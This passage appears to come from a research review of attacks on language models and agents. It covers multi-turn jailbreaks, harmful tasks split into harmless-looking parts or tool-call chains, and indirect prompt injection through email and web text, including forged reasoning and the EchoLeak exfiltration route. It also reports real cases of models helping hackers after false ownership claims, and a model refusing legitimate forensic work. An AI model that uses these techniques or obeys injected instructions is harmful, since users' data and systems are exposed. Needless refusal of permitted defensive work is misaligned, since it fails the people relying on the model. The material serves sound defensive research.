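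### Tests of fifteen commercial models

Most of the models in these experiments are old. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from Cisco, tested 15 closed models that were recent in May 2026. They sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts, and across all 15 they ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. The multi-turn attacks used five strategies, including role-play, gradual escalation and reframing a request after a refusal. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

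| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |

Attacks on the five Claude models succeeded 11.2% to 16.2% of the time over many turns, compared with less than 4% in a single turn. Turning on reasoning, which makes the model work through a problem before it answers, halved the multi-turn success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast. The attacker's strategy mattered less than which model was attacked. Averaged over all the models, role-play succeeded 29.9% of the time and gradual escalation, the least effective strategy, succeeded 20.0% of the time.

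Amazon's three Nova models are exceptions, because they resisted multi-turn attacks much better than single-turn ones. This gap must come from differences between the two sets of attacks. Extra turns cannot weaken the best available attack, since an attacker can always open with the best single-turn prompt. Cisco's researchers had chosen some of the single-turn prompts because they worked well, and these seem to have been particularly effective against the Nova models.

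This affects the other rows too. GPT-5.4's rise from 2.7% to 24.7% mixes the effect of extra turns with the effect of different attacks, and the report gives no way to separate them. The report does show that a model can refuse nearly everything in a single-turn test and still fail about a quarter of the time in a different, interactive test, which may be enough for someone choosing a model.

The figures for individual models are also less precise than the large totals suggest. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, which would give GPT-5.4's rate a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way if the attacks were independent. But those attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model, with nearly five in each. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the margin could be as wide as 9 points. And because the rate is per attack, 25% does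 not mean that a quarter of the conversations ended in harm.

Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are unsafe on their own. It tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a product would normally add. Chang argues in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that such safeguards reduce the risk without eliminating it. This is plausible, but Cisco's tests did not measure the safeguards' effect.

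### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

Llama-3-8B with extra safety training, the model on which X-Teaming needed 40 plans, also shows how a defence can look good against the wrong attacker. The training data came from the designers of an attack called ActorAttack. According to Rahman and colleagues, ActorAttack succeeded on 79.0% of requests against the ordinary model and 21.4% against the trained one. X-Teaming succeeded on 85.5% and 91.8%. The training had protected the model against the attack it came from and apparently against little else. (The comparison slightly flatters X-Teaming, because Rahman and colleagues had chosen its settings by trying them on the trained model.)

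A defender has to commit to a defence before the attacker starts work. If the defence is fixed, the attacker can study it, try thousands of variations of a prompt until one gets through, and then reuse it. Prompts that researchers collected before the defence existed can't represent this attacker, because nobody wrote them to get past that defence. Computer security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how the system works, partly because such secrets rarely last.

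Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied this standard to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to break it. In each automated method, a program repeatedly proposes prompts, scores the results and uses the best prompts to propose better ones. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They checked the successful attacks manually.

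Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. The original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the 12. A rate near zero against a fixed set of prompts is therefore very weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. These results don't measure how many attackers would make the effort, and a defence that makes attacks harder may still be worth having.

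One of the 12 defences, Prompt Sandwiching, resembles SafeEnd in putting the defender's words last. It repeats the user's task after any untrusted text. Against a standard set of injected instructions, Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% for defences of this kind. Their adaptive search raised the rate to more than 95%. One successful attack presented the malicious task as something the assistant had to do before it could complete the user's task, so repeating the user's task did not stop it. Coming last in the prompt therefore does not by itself give a defence a lasting advantage. SafeEnd might do better because it ends with a refusal instead of a task and deals with jailbreaks, but finding out would require an attack designed against it.

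SafeEnd's result of 0.0% against X-Teaming is not such a test, even though X-Teaming adapts. X-Teaming's optimiser runs only when a score falls. A model that refuses every message gets the lowest score every time, so the score never falls and the optimiser never runs. The attacking model can still vary its messages, but it does so without the component meant to deal with setbacks. An attacker who knew about SafeEnd would need only a few minutes to change the rule that triggers the optimiser.

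Three of the figures that Chen and colleagues report for SafeEnd match figures in the earlier X-Teaming paper, which suggests that they took some of them from it. Rahman and colleagues report that successful X-Teaming conversations averaged 2,649 tokens on GPT-4o and 5,330 on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Chen and colleagues give the same two numbers as average prompt lengths in their experiments with SafeEnd. The undefended rate for Crescendo against GPT-4o is 46.0% in both papers. If Chen and colleagues took the undefended rates from the X-Teaming paper, SafeEnd's "before" and "after" results come from different experiments, and the size of the improvement is less certain than it looks.

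### Misleading the attacker's judge

An automated attacker that adapts needs a judge to measure its progress. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) exploits this weakness with a defence that passes each of the model's replies through a second model. The second model rewrites the reply so that it keeps its meaning but a judge is likely to rate it as more harmful. A separate check discards the rewrite unless it and the original imply each other.

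Suppose an attack would normally score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 over five turns, and the program moves on only when a score beats the best so far. If the rewriter makes the first reply score 3, the next two replies, at 2 and 3, don't beat it, so the program revises questions that were working. If the rewriter makes a harmless reply score 5, the program counts the attack as a success and stops without obtaining anything useful.

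To train the rewriter, Gong and colleagues collected pairs of replies with the same meaning but different harmfulness ratings from LlamaGuard. They trained it on which reply in each pair was rated more harmful, not on the ratings, because a defender can't know which judge an attacker will use or how its scores are scaled. In tests on GPT-4o, the defence lowered the success of all five multi-turn attacks and both single-turn attacks they tried. Rewriting only the first reply was enough to weaken X-Teaming. The defence reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly.

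A harmful answer is just as harmful after D-Judge rewrites it, because the meaning stays the same. The defence works only by keeping the attacker from reaching such an answer, and it depends on the attacker trusting an automated score. The red-teamers at Scale read the replies themselves, so a program's score of 5 would not have made them stop at a harmless answer. SEMA, once trained, does not use the replies at all.

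An attacker who knew about the rewriting could also adjust for it, for example by having another model restate each reply in neutral language before scoring it. Gong and colleagues found that D-Judge and circuit breakers together protected a model better than either alone, and a refusal example could also be combined with D-Judge. A test like the one Nasr and colleagues ran could show whether that combination would withstand an attacker who knew about both parts.

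## Harmful tasks divided into parts that look harmless

In a decomposition attack, the attacker divides a harmful task into parts that a model would do for anyone and then combines the results. Unlike an attacker who only adapts his approach, he never has to get a harmful answer out of the model. No single message, tool call or session has to contain anything objectionable, because the harm appears only when the results are combined.

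### One task in five parts

Suppose a manager wants to know which employee wrote an anonymous complaint about him. An office assistant would probably refuse to unmask the writer, so he asks it for five other things:

1. a list of the staff who were in the office on a certain day
2. a list of the staff who can open a certain project folder
3. a description of the writing style of an unsigned page
4. a list of the old staff reports that best match that description
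5. a table that merges the three lists and puts the names with the most matches first

What a monitor can detect depends on its observation scope and on how the manager spreads out his requests:

| Observation scope | All five requests in one session | Each request in its own session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One turn | An ordinary office task | An ordinary office task |
| One session | A search for the author of an unsigned page | An ordinary office task |
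| Several linked sessions | A search for the author of an unsigned page | The same search, if the monitor links the right sessions |

The manager could also merge the lists himself in a spreadsheet. Even a complete record of his sessions would then lack the step that produces the name. If he used assistants from several companies, no single company would have all the parts. In an escalation attack, by contrast, the model's last answer is itself harmful.

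In their survey, Li and colleagues list only three session-splitting attacks, and their experiments cover only attacks within one conversation. Their conclusion that a monitor needs linked sessions to detect session splitting follows from the definition of the attack, not from a measurement.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested whether the parts look harmless in practice. Their benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks for agents, including financial crime, falsifying records and identifying whistleblowers. To create the tasks, they listed 335 neutral actions an agent could take, such as querying a database, wrote 101 plans by hand in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and filled in the plans with particular actions, files and names. GPT-4o then divided each task into three to nine requests, six on average. One of its methods was to separate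 an operation from the detail that makes it harmful. An early request saves the detail in a file, and a later request refers to the file without repeating its contents.

Given each request separately, three safety classifiers labelled about 97% of them harmless. But a classifier has several chances to flag a divided task. If the flags were independent, a six-part task would go unflagged 83% of the time (0.97⁶), so about one task in six would trigger at least one flag. Whether this helps a defender depends on how often the classifiers flag ordinary office requests. If that rate is also 3%, a flag is no evidence that a request belongs to a harmful task.

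Kothamasu and colleagues found that leading commercial agents refused most of the harmful tasks when given them whole, but very few of the parts. They required the tasks to be too hard for a weak model without safety training, since an attacker with such a model could ask it for the whole task instead of dividing it. Decomposition is therefore mainly a threat when a task needs a capable model and the capable models refuse to do it whole.

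### Traces of real use

Evidence that criminals divide tasks comes from logs of their own prompts. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save the user's prompts on the computer where they run. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), some hackers accidentally exposed their logs online. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, collected these logs and published its analysis in August 2026.

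Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes attackers who spread risky work over several sessions and files. The clearest case is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran break-ins without supervision for several months. It divided the work among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles and 15 numbered sets of instructions. No agent had the whole objective, and the instructions mostly used neutral verbs instead of hacking terms. The operators broke into systems mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found almost no sign that the models had objected.

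This shows that attackers use decomposition, but not that they need it. Talos does not give the total number of logs or attackers, or the share who divided their tasks. Nobody tested whether the same models would have refused the undivided task. Talos attributes the success to guardrails that evaluate each request on its own. That is too simple, because a model normally has the earlier part of its session in the context window. The explanation works better for a system like Hephaestus, which spread the work over many agents.

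Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more organised case. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its software used Claude to divide each intrusion into technical jobs, such as scanning a system or checking whether a password worked, and passed these to separate Claude sub-agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The software kept track of the whole attack and collected results from many sessions.

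The operators also lied about their purpose, claiming to work for legitimate security firms and telling Claude that it was helping to test defences. Since Claude did some of the dividing, at least one instance probably received more than a harmless fragment, and the lie may have mattered most there. Anthropic does not reproduce the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much the division and the lie each contributed.

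Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic attributes its eventual detection of the campaign to how sustained the activity was, which suggests that the pattern of use revealed the group when the individual requests had not. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

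### Chains of tool calls

An agent can do harm through a series of actions even if it never writes a harmful sentence. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to compress an important document, then delete the original as a duplicate, and finally clear out all compressed files to save space. Each request is routine, but together they leave no copy of the document.

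STAC, short for Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, builds such sequences automatically:

1. A language model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last one does the damage.
2. A second component runs every call in a simulated environment and repairs those that fail, for instance because a file doesn't exist.
3. Another model works backwards from the repaired chain and writes a plausible user message for each call except the last.
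4. An attacking model receives this prepared history and has up to three turns to get the real agent to make the final call.

The second step matters because a plan that looks sound often fails when an agent tries to carry it out. Li, He and colleagues produced 483 verified chains and tried them on agents running eight different models. The attack succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, ranging from 77.8% for Magistral-Small to 95.0% for GPT-4.1-mini. Agents explicitly refused in less than 4% of cases.

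These rates apply only to the last step. The attacker supplied the earlier calls as a finished history, much like the forged transcripts that Russinovich and Salem used. The agents never carried out those calls themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often they would have refused partway through the chain. Li, He and colleagues argue that a real attacker could also forge a history, for example through a stolen account.

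They also measured how much the history contributes. On 390 of the cases, a single prompt that asked for the final result without any history succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack. But the full attack had up to three tries at the final step. Across all the agents, average success rose from 80.0% on the first try to 91.2% by the third, so the extra tries probably account for part of the gap.

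The rates were much lower on real tools. The team attacked GPT-4.1 through a working file server and a browser, with an attacker who knew only the tools' descriptions and had to discover the rest. Prepared chains succeeded on 35.5% of tasks and improvised attacks on 12.5%, a difference of only about seven tasks out of 32. The 91.2% is closer to what an insider or a company's own testers could achieve, since they would know which files and accounts exist.

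Li, He and colleagues then added various defences to the agent's system prompt. These are the attack success rates against GPT-4.1, in per cent, after one try and after three tries at the final step:

| Defence | One try | Three tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.4 | 93.4 |
| Marking the user's text with a special character | 85.3 | 92.5 |
| A list of ten ways agents fail | 85.1 | 93.2 |
| Summarising the user's overall intent | 79.3 | 87.0 |
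| Weighing harms and benefits before each call | 58.6 | 86.7 |
| Lessons from earlier attacks (ToolShield) | 68.5 | 78.1 |

Two of these defences told the agent to consider the whole conversation, which a defence against a chain within one session should require. Weighing harms and benefits helped considerably at first, but most of the gain disappeared when the attacker could try again. ToolShield held up best, though it had the advantage of learning from attacks in the same environments.

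When the attacking model received the exact text of the defence and an instruction to get around it, its success fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. It had given up the natural flow of the conversation for obvious tricks such as hypothetical framing. A competent attacker can ignore information that doesn't help, so the drop shows a weakness in the attacking model rather than a strength in the defence. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tested with a search that kept whatever worked, and nobody seems to have tried such a search against this defence.

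Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, tested chains on newer models. Their benchmark has 644 cases in 28 environments and covers five kinds of attack, some of which work through material the agent reads or remembers. Two kinds come from the user. In one, the attacker tries to talk the agent into the whole harmful task, in the manner of X-Teaming. In the other, he leads it through a chain of harmless-looking tool calls built with a method adapted from STAC. Jiang and colleagues also tried two defences, a safety reminder in the system prompt and a classifier, Llama Guard, that checks for adversarial prompts. These are the success rates in per cent:

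| Agent | Persuasion | Tool chain | Persuasion, with reminder | Tool chain, with reminder | Persuasion, with classifier | Tool chain, with classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 | 78.1 | 96.3 | 41.4 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3 | 90.4 | 24.1 | 76.0 | 50.0 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 94.1 | 39.3 | 82.4 | 71.0 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 94.6 | 20.7 | 75.7 | 55.4 | 48.6 |
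| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2 | 95.9 | 10.3 | 61.2 | 46.4 | 49.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2 | 73.3 | 6.9 | 57.9 | 24.7 | 46.7 |

Chains worked better than persuasion on every agent, by the widest margins on Gemini and Claude, which resisted persuasion best. The comparison isn't quite even, because the attacker had up to 20 turns for a chain and only seven for persuasion. Still, the 46-point gap on Claude is large, and it fits the idea that safety training works on requests whose purpose is visible.

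The reminder lowered the average success rate of persuasion from 56% to 24%, but that of chains only from 91% to 72%. A general instruction to be careful seems to help most when something in the request looks harmful.

The classifier had the opposite pattern, which Jiang and colleagues do not explain. It hardly affected persuasion but cut the average for chains to 54%, although the messages in a chain are supposed to look innocent. Some of the messages may not have been innocent enough, or long chains may simply give the classifier more opportunities to interrupt. A successful chain against Qwen-3 took 8.5 turns on average, and if a single flag stops the attack, flagging 8% of messages at random would be enough to halve its success. An honest user with a long task would be interrupted in the same way. Testing the classifier on harmless chains of the same length would show which explanation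 is right.

### Parts that meet in a file

The parts of a harmful task can also be combined in an agent's workspace rather than in a conversation. *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents* examines attacks in which an early interaction leaves behind an innocent-looking file or log. Much later, perhaps in a different agent or at another stage of the work, a harmless-looking action uses that file and completes the harmful task. A monitor that follows only one conversation misses part of the attack. In its most favourable comparison, the study reports a success rate 28.3 percentage points above that of the best earlier attack.

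The weakness is that many systems don't record where a file came from. The proposed remedy is to attach to every file a history of the steps that produced it, and to pass this history on to anything made from the file. In the anonymous complaint example, the final table would carry a note that it draws on building records, an unsigned complaint and old staff reports.

Sometimes the attacker sends one message and the system divides the task itself. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied workplace systems in which one model turns a request into a plan and assigns the subtasks to other agents. In 14 scenarios from finance, security and personnel work, 71% of requests led to a plan that broke a policy, although every subtask passed six kinds of classifier.

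This arrangement is easier to defend because the whole plan exists in one place before any agent acts. A model that reviewed the complete plan, combined with a program that tracked where sensitive information would flow, caught every confirmed attack with no false alarms. However, the sample is small. If each scenario counts once, 71% is ten attacks, and a detector that misses a quarter of attacks would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

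### What a refusal example has to work on

SafeEnd is meant to restore a refusal that the attacker has suppressed. The manager's request for a list of the staff who were in the office is acceptable, and a well-trained model should fulfil it, so SafeEnd has no refusal to restore.

A defence that strengthens refusals in general has the same problem. If an honest manager and a dishonest one send the same message in a new session, the model receives the same tokens from both. A defence that works only on those tokens must treat both managers alike, so a refusal example that stopped the dishonest manager would also stop the honest one.

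The prospects are a little better when the whole chain is in one session, because the history then contains the evidence. A refusal at the end of the context might make the agent more cautious about the final step. But the SafeEnd example concerns an openly harmful question, while the agent needs to connect several actions that each look harmless. STAC tested a defence that addresses this directly, in which the agent was told to summarise the user's intent, but the attack success rate was still 87.0% after three tries. That instruction was in the system prompt, so moving it to the end of the context might work better.

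A model can refuse correctly but too late. One person in Talos's logs was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test his own defenses. The model began to object as the real targets became clear and kept objecting, but it had already delivered the basic software.

### Monitors that connect the parts

If the evidence of a harmful task is spread across sessions, a defender can try to link them. Kothamasu and colleagues discuss a proposal by Brown and colleagues (2025) for a monitor that keeps each user's last k requests and checks whether they are harmful when taken together. They point out that an attacker can get around this by using several accounts or several companies' models.

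The attacker can also space the parts out. Suppose the monitor keeps the last 50 requests and the attacker puts 20 unrelated ones between consecutive parts of a five-part task. The parts then fall at positions 1, 22, 43, 64 and 85, so the monitor never holds more than three of them at once. A longer record would contain all five, but also much more innocent material. In the LongGuard experiments, classifiers missed more harmful passages as the neutral text around them grew, which suggests that a longer record may make the harmful parts harder to detect.

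False alarms may be the harder problem, because very few users are attackers. In a hypothetical service with a million users, 100 of whom are dividing up harmful tasks, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to drop to about one in 11,000 harmless users. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor is that accurate would require testing it on about 33,000 harmless user histories without a single false alarm, far more than any of the studies here used.

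Linking a user's sessions can also make innocent work look suspicious, even when no single session would. A security consultant scans systems, tests passwords and writes reports on weaknesses, and a novelist may ask about poisons one week and police procedure the next. The monitor has to store and search months of conversations, which for many people include medical, legal and family matters. Connecting several accounts to one attacker requires still more data, such as payment details or network addresses, and would sometimes join the histories of people who merely share an office or a home.

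Providers can detect some signs of misuse while reading less private text. GTG-1002 sent requests faster than any human could, and a provider can notice that without working out what each request is for. A patient attacker would slow down, but would then lose much of the advantage of automation.

Tracking the state of an agent's workspace may be the most practical option for companies that run their own agents. With the file histories described above, a company could forbid any output that combines an anonymous complaint with named employees' writing, whatever the user says he wants. The company would not have to guess the user's intent or have access to unrelated conversations. But someone has to think of the forbidden combination in advance, and a legitimate internal investigation would need an exception. The history is also lost when a user copies text out of the system by hand.

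### When a claim of permission is enough

Most of the attackers in Cisco Talos's logs used simpler methods than these. Talos found no sophisticated encoding, and one of the most common methods was to claim to own the system under attack. Others said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report weaknesses.

In one case, a model objected that a mass email campaign was close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up with the sender. The operator replied that they were his former users. The model then withdrew its objection and offered an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies. When another operator tried to run an exploit against a live website, the model refused and asked for written authorisation. In other sessions, he briefly assured the model that he owned the site or the server,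 and password attacks followed.

Such claims have the same effect as dividing the task, since both leave the model with a request that would be acceptable if things were as they appear. A refusal example can't help much here either, because it doesn't show who owns a server. A provider could check some claims outside the conversation, for example by asking the user to place a code on the website he claims to own. That would be easier than linking everyone's sessions, and it would directly address the method that Talos found so often.

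Refusing all such requests would hurt defenders, who make many of the same requests. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that during a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response.

Talos's sample probably understates how much effort attackers need, because it contains people who were careless enough to expose their own logs. Careful attackers, who may divide their tasks more thoroughly, are less likely to appear in it. The sample also reflects the safeguards at the time. Attackers have little reason to build elaborate chains while a sentence is enough, but stricter checks on ownership would give them a reason to. Some would switch to another model instead, as one operator did when a model refused to help him find weaknesses in an app. The second model, which had no safety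 training, did the work.

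## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

When an assistant reads its user's email, any stranger who writes to that address can attempt an indirect prompt injection. Unlike the operators in Talos's logs, who lied to the model about what they owned, the user here is honest and usually doesn't know that an attack is taking place.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of hiding instructions in what a model reads, when researchers mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. They showed that text on a web page could steer Bing Chat even when a person viewing the page could not see the text. Their demonstrations did not establish how often the attack would work.

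### From a summary to a forwarded file

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to summarise her unread email. The assistant can also open her files and send mail. A stranger has sent her an invitation to a trade fair and added a line at the bottom instructing the assistant to forward her budget file to an outside address.

1. The model requests the unread messages by writing a tool call, and the software around it carries out the call.
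2. The software copies the messages into the context window, with a label that marks them as the output of a tool.
3. The model now has Maria's request, several ordinary emails and the stranger's line in the same window, and it has to produce the next piece of text.
4. If it treats the line as part of an email, it writes the summary. If it treats the line as an instruction, it writes a tool call that sends the file.
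5. The software sends the file, because the call comes from Maria's own assistant and Maria has permission to send files.
6. The model writes a summary of the emails, which may not mention the file at all.

The summary may be good, so Maria has no reason to look further. A log of the tool calls would show the transfer, but such logs are usually too long and complex for people to check (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

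Security researchers label each source of text as trusted or untrusted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats the system prompt and the user's own messages as trusted, and everything else as untrusted, including web pages, files, email, stored memories and the output of other agents. It assumes that the attacker controls at least one untrusted source and knows which defences are in place, but does not control the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules.

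Besides email, Greshake and colleagues list other places where an attacker can hide instructions, such as web pages that a search will find, code that programmers import, pictures, and text that a user copies from the attacker's site and pastes into a chat. An injection could also copy itself into the assistant's stored memory and persist after the session ends.

### How the model judges who is speaking

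Developers try to prevent these attacks by training the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of text by authority. The system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks tool output, which the model should treat as information and never as instructions. Labels mark the source of each piece of text, but the model receives the labels and text in one sequence, so it has to learn how much authority each token has.

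Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models identify the source of a text mainly by how it sounds. To measure this, they trained probes on models' activations. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under each of five labels: system, user, tool output, the assistant's reply and the model's own reasoning. Since the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the labels' effect on the activations.

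The researchers then applied the probes to messages that real people had written to chatbots, but labelled the messages as tool output. On four open models, the probes still gave this text a 76 to 88% probability of coming from the user, and at most a 20% probability of coming from a tool. In one conversation about gardening, the probes gave passages of the model's reasoning about an 85% probability of being reasoning, even when the whole conversation was labelled as user text.

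The team then tested whether these readings predicted whether an attack would succeed. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a private file. The command never changed, but the text around it came from 212 templates, some of which claimed that the user had written it. Over 1,000 attempts, grouped by how strongly the command registered as the user's, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% of the time in the highest.

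A framing that makes a command sound like the user's may also make it more persuasive, which could explain part of this relationship. Ye and colleagues found that the readings still predicted success among the templates that presented the command as the user's, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. They varied the wording and measured the activations, so the experiment doesn't show what changing the activations alone would do.

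Ye and colleagues also found that sounding like the user isn't enough for an attack to work reliably, so role confusion can't be the whole explanation. When a web page contained a plain fake command from the user, every model except one ignored it in at least 98 of 100 attempts. The team thinks the models had learned to recognise this familiar type of attack without correctly perceiving its source. When the team added a forged passage of reasoning in the model's own style, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70% on all the models.

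The style itself mattered. In a related test with harmful chat requests, forged reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, but 10% of the time after another model rewrote it in a different style while keeping the argument.

### Why a refusal example fits poorly

"Forward the budget file to this address" is a normal request if it comes from Maria but theft if it comes from a stranger, even though the words, the file and the resulting tool call can be identical. SafeEnd's example can remind the model that some subjects are off limits, but it doesn't indicate who may give the agent instructions.

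If the example did make the model refuse, the model might refuse Maria's own request along with the stranger's. Her file would be protected, but her email wouldn't be summarised. This would also give the stranger an easier attack, because anyone could stop her assistant from working by sending her an email that looked like an injection.

A better demonstration would show an assistant ignoring a command in an email and finishing the summary. This might help, but the model would still have to recognise where the command came from, which is the step that fails according to Ye and colleagues.

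It would also have to distinguish hostile instructions from useful ones. An agent that repairs a program may need to follow installation steps in somebody else's documentation. *StepGuard* (2026), a study of models that check an agent's actions, uses the AgentDyn test collection, which includes helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that ignored every instruction it read would presumably fail some of those tasks.

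SafeEnd is also difficult to use with agents because its refusal example needs to come just before the reply, and every tool call adds new text to the window. The software would have to insert the example again after each tool result, including the hundreds of harmless ones in a long task.

### EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs described an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. They named it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how an email from outside a company could make Copilot send out the company's internal data. Three transfers had to succeed, and Microsoft had a safeguard against each of them:

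| What moved | From | To | Safeguard that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker's instructions | An outside email | Copilot's context window | A classifier for injected instructions |
| Internal data, written into a web address | Copilot's context window | Copilot's reply | A filter that removed outside links |
| The same data | The employee's browser | The attacker's server | A list of approved sites for loading images |

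The classifier missed the email because the email's instructions seemed meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI system. The link filter missed the web address because it was written in a less common format. The address was for an image, so the browser requested it automatically, and the request contained the data. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch material from other servers on request.

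Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers filled the email with sections on many common office subjects and repeated the instructions in each.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished fixing it in May. The public vulnerability record was published on 11 June. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of that record, lists no known exploitation, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. EchoLeak therefore shows that the attack worked on a widely used product, but does not show that criminals used it.

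The record contains two severity scores. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft also judged that the damage extended beyond the faulty component and that an attacker could alter some data, while the database judged neither to be the case. Ravia goes further and claims a complete compromise of data integrity, which neither score supports. (Aim sells protection against such attacks.)

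Ravia calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation". An outside email caused the model to use internal data that the sender had no right to see. In a blog post, Willison (2025) describes three conditions that together allow this sort of theft: a system has access to private data, takes in text from an attacker and has some way to send data out. A designer can stop the theft by removing any one of these conditions, even if the model still obeys the attacker. For example, if an assistant summarises outside email but can't see private files, an attacker can steal only the email.

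### Counting completed tasks as well as attacks

An agent that refused every task would have an attack success rate of zero, so a fair test of a defence must also measure the agent's usefulness. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures both in simulations of an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases.

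AgentDojo produces three scores:

- the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks
- the share of cases in which it completes the user's task during an attack, with no harmful side effects
- the share of cases in which the attacker reaches his goal

A program calculates the scores by checking what changed, such as whether money left an account. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent could also fool the judge.

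In 2024, no model completed more than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. The main attack inserted an instruction for the agent to do another task first. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases when the message correctly named both the model and the user, and in 45.8% when it named neither. A wrong name halved the success rate, so omitting names works better for an attacker who doesn't know them.

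The attacks succeeded most often in the Slack tasks, at 92%, probably because the attacker controlled much of the text the agent read there. They never achieved one goal in the travel tasks, which required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details. The agent often did only one of the two.

Injections near the end of a tool's output worked best, with success rates of up to 70%. SafeEnd also depends on being close to the reply, so defenders and attackers compete for the same position.

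Researchers still use AgentDojo, although developers have had two years to train against its original attacks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, tested 13 models on it.

### Results for newer models

Dziemian and colleagues collected new attacks through a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks for a list of urgent emails, and a marketing email contains instructions for the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the list. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it.

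Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because of the second condition, these rates understate how often the models took the harmful action. Opus took it in roughly 2% of attempts and Gemini in about 16%, but in nearly half of Gemini's cases its reply failed the judge's criteria, for instance by revealing what it had done.

Few attacks worked on Opus, but many of those that did also worked on other models. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus for 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition. When the researchers tried 44 of the successful attacks on the other models, between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. They also tried attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, on Opus, and none worked. A developer who tests a strong model only with attacks that beat a weak one could wrongly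 conclude that the strong model is safe.

Forged reasoning was the most successful of the 27 strategies the researchers identified, as Ye and colleagues would predict. Its success rate was 4.3%, only slightly above the rate of about 3.2% for all attempts. Most models had reasoning turned off, which may have reduced the effect.

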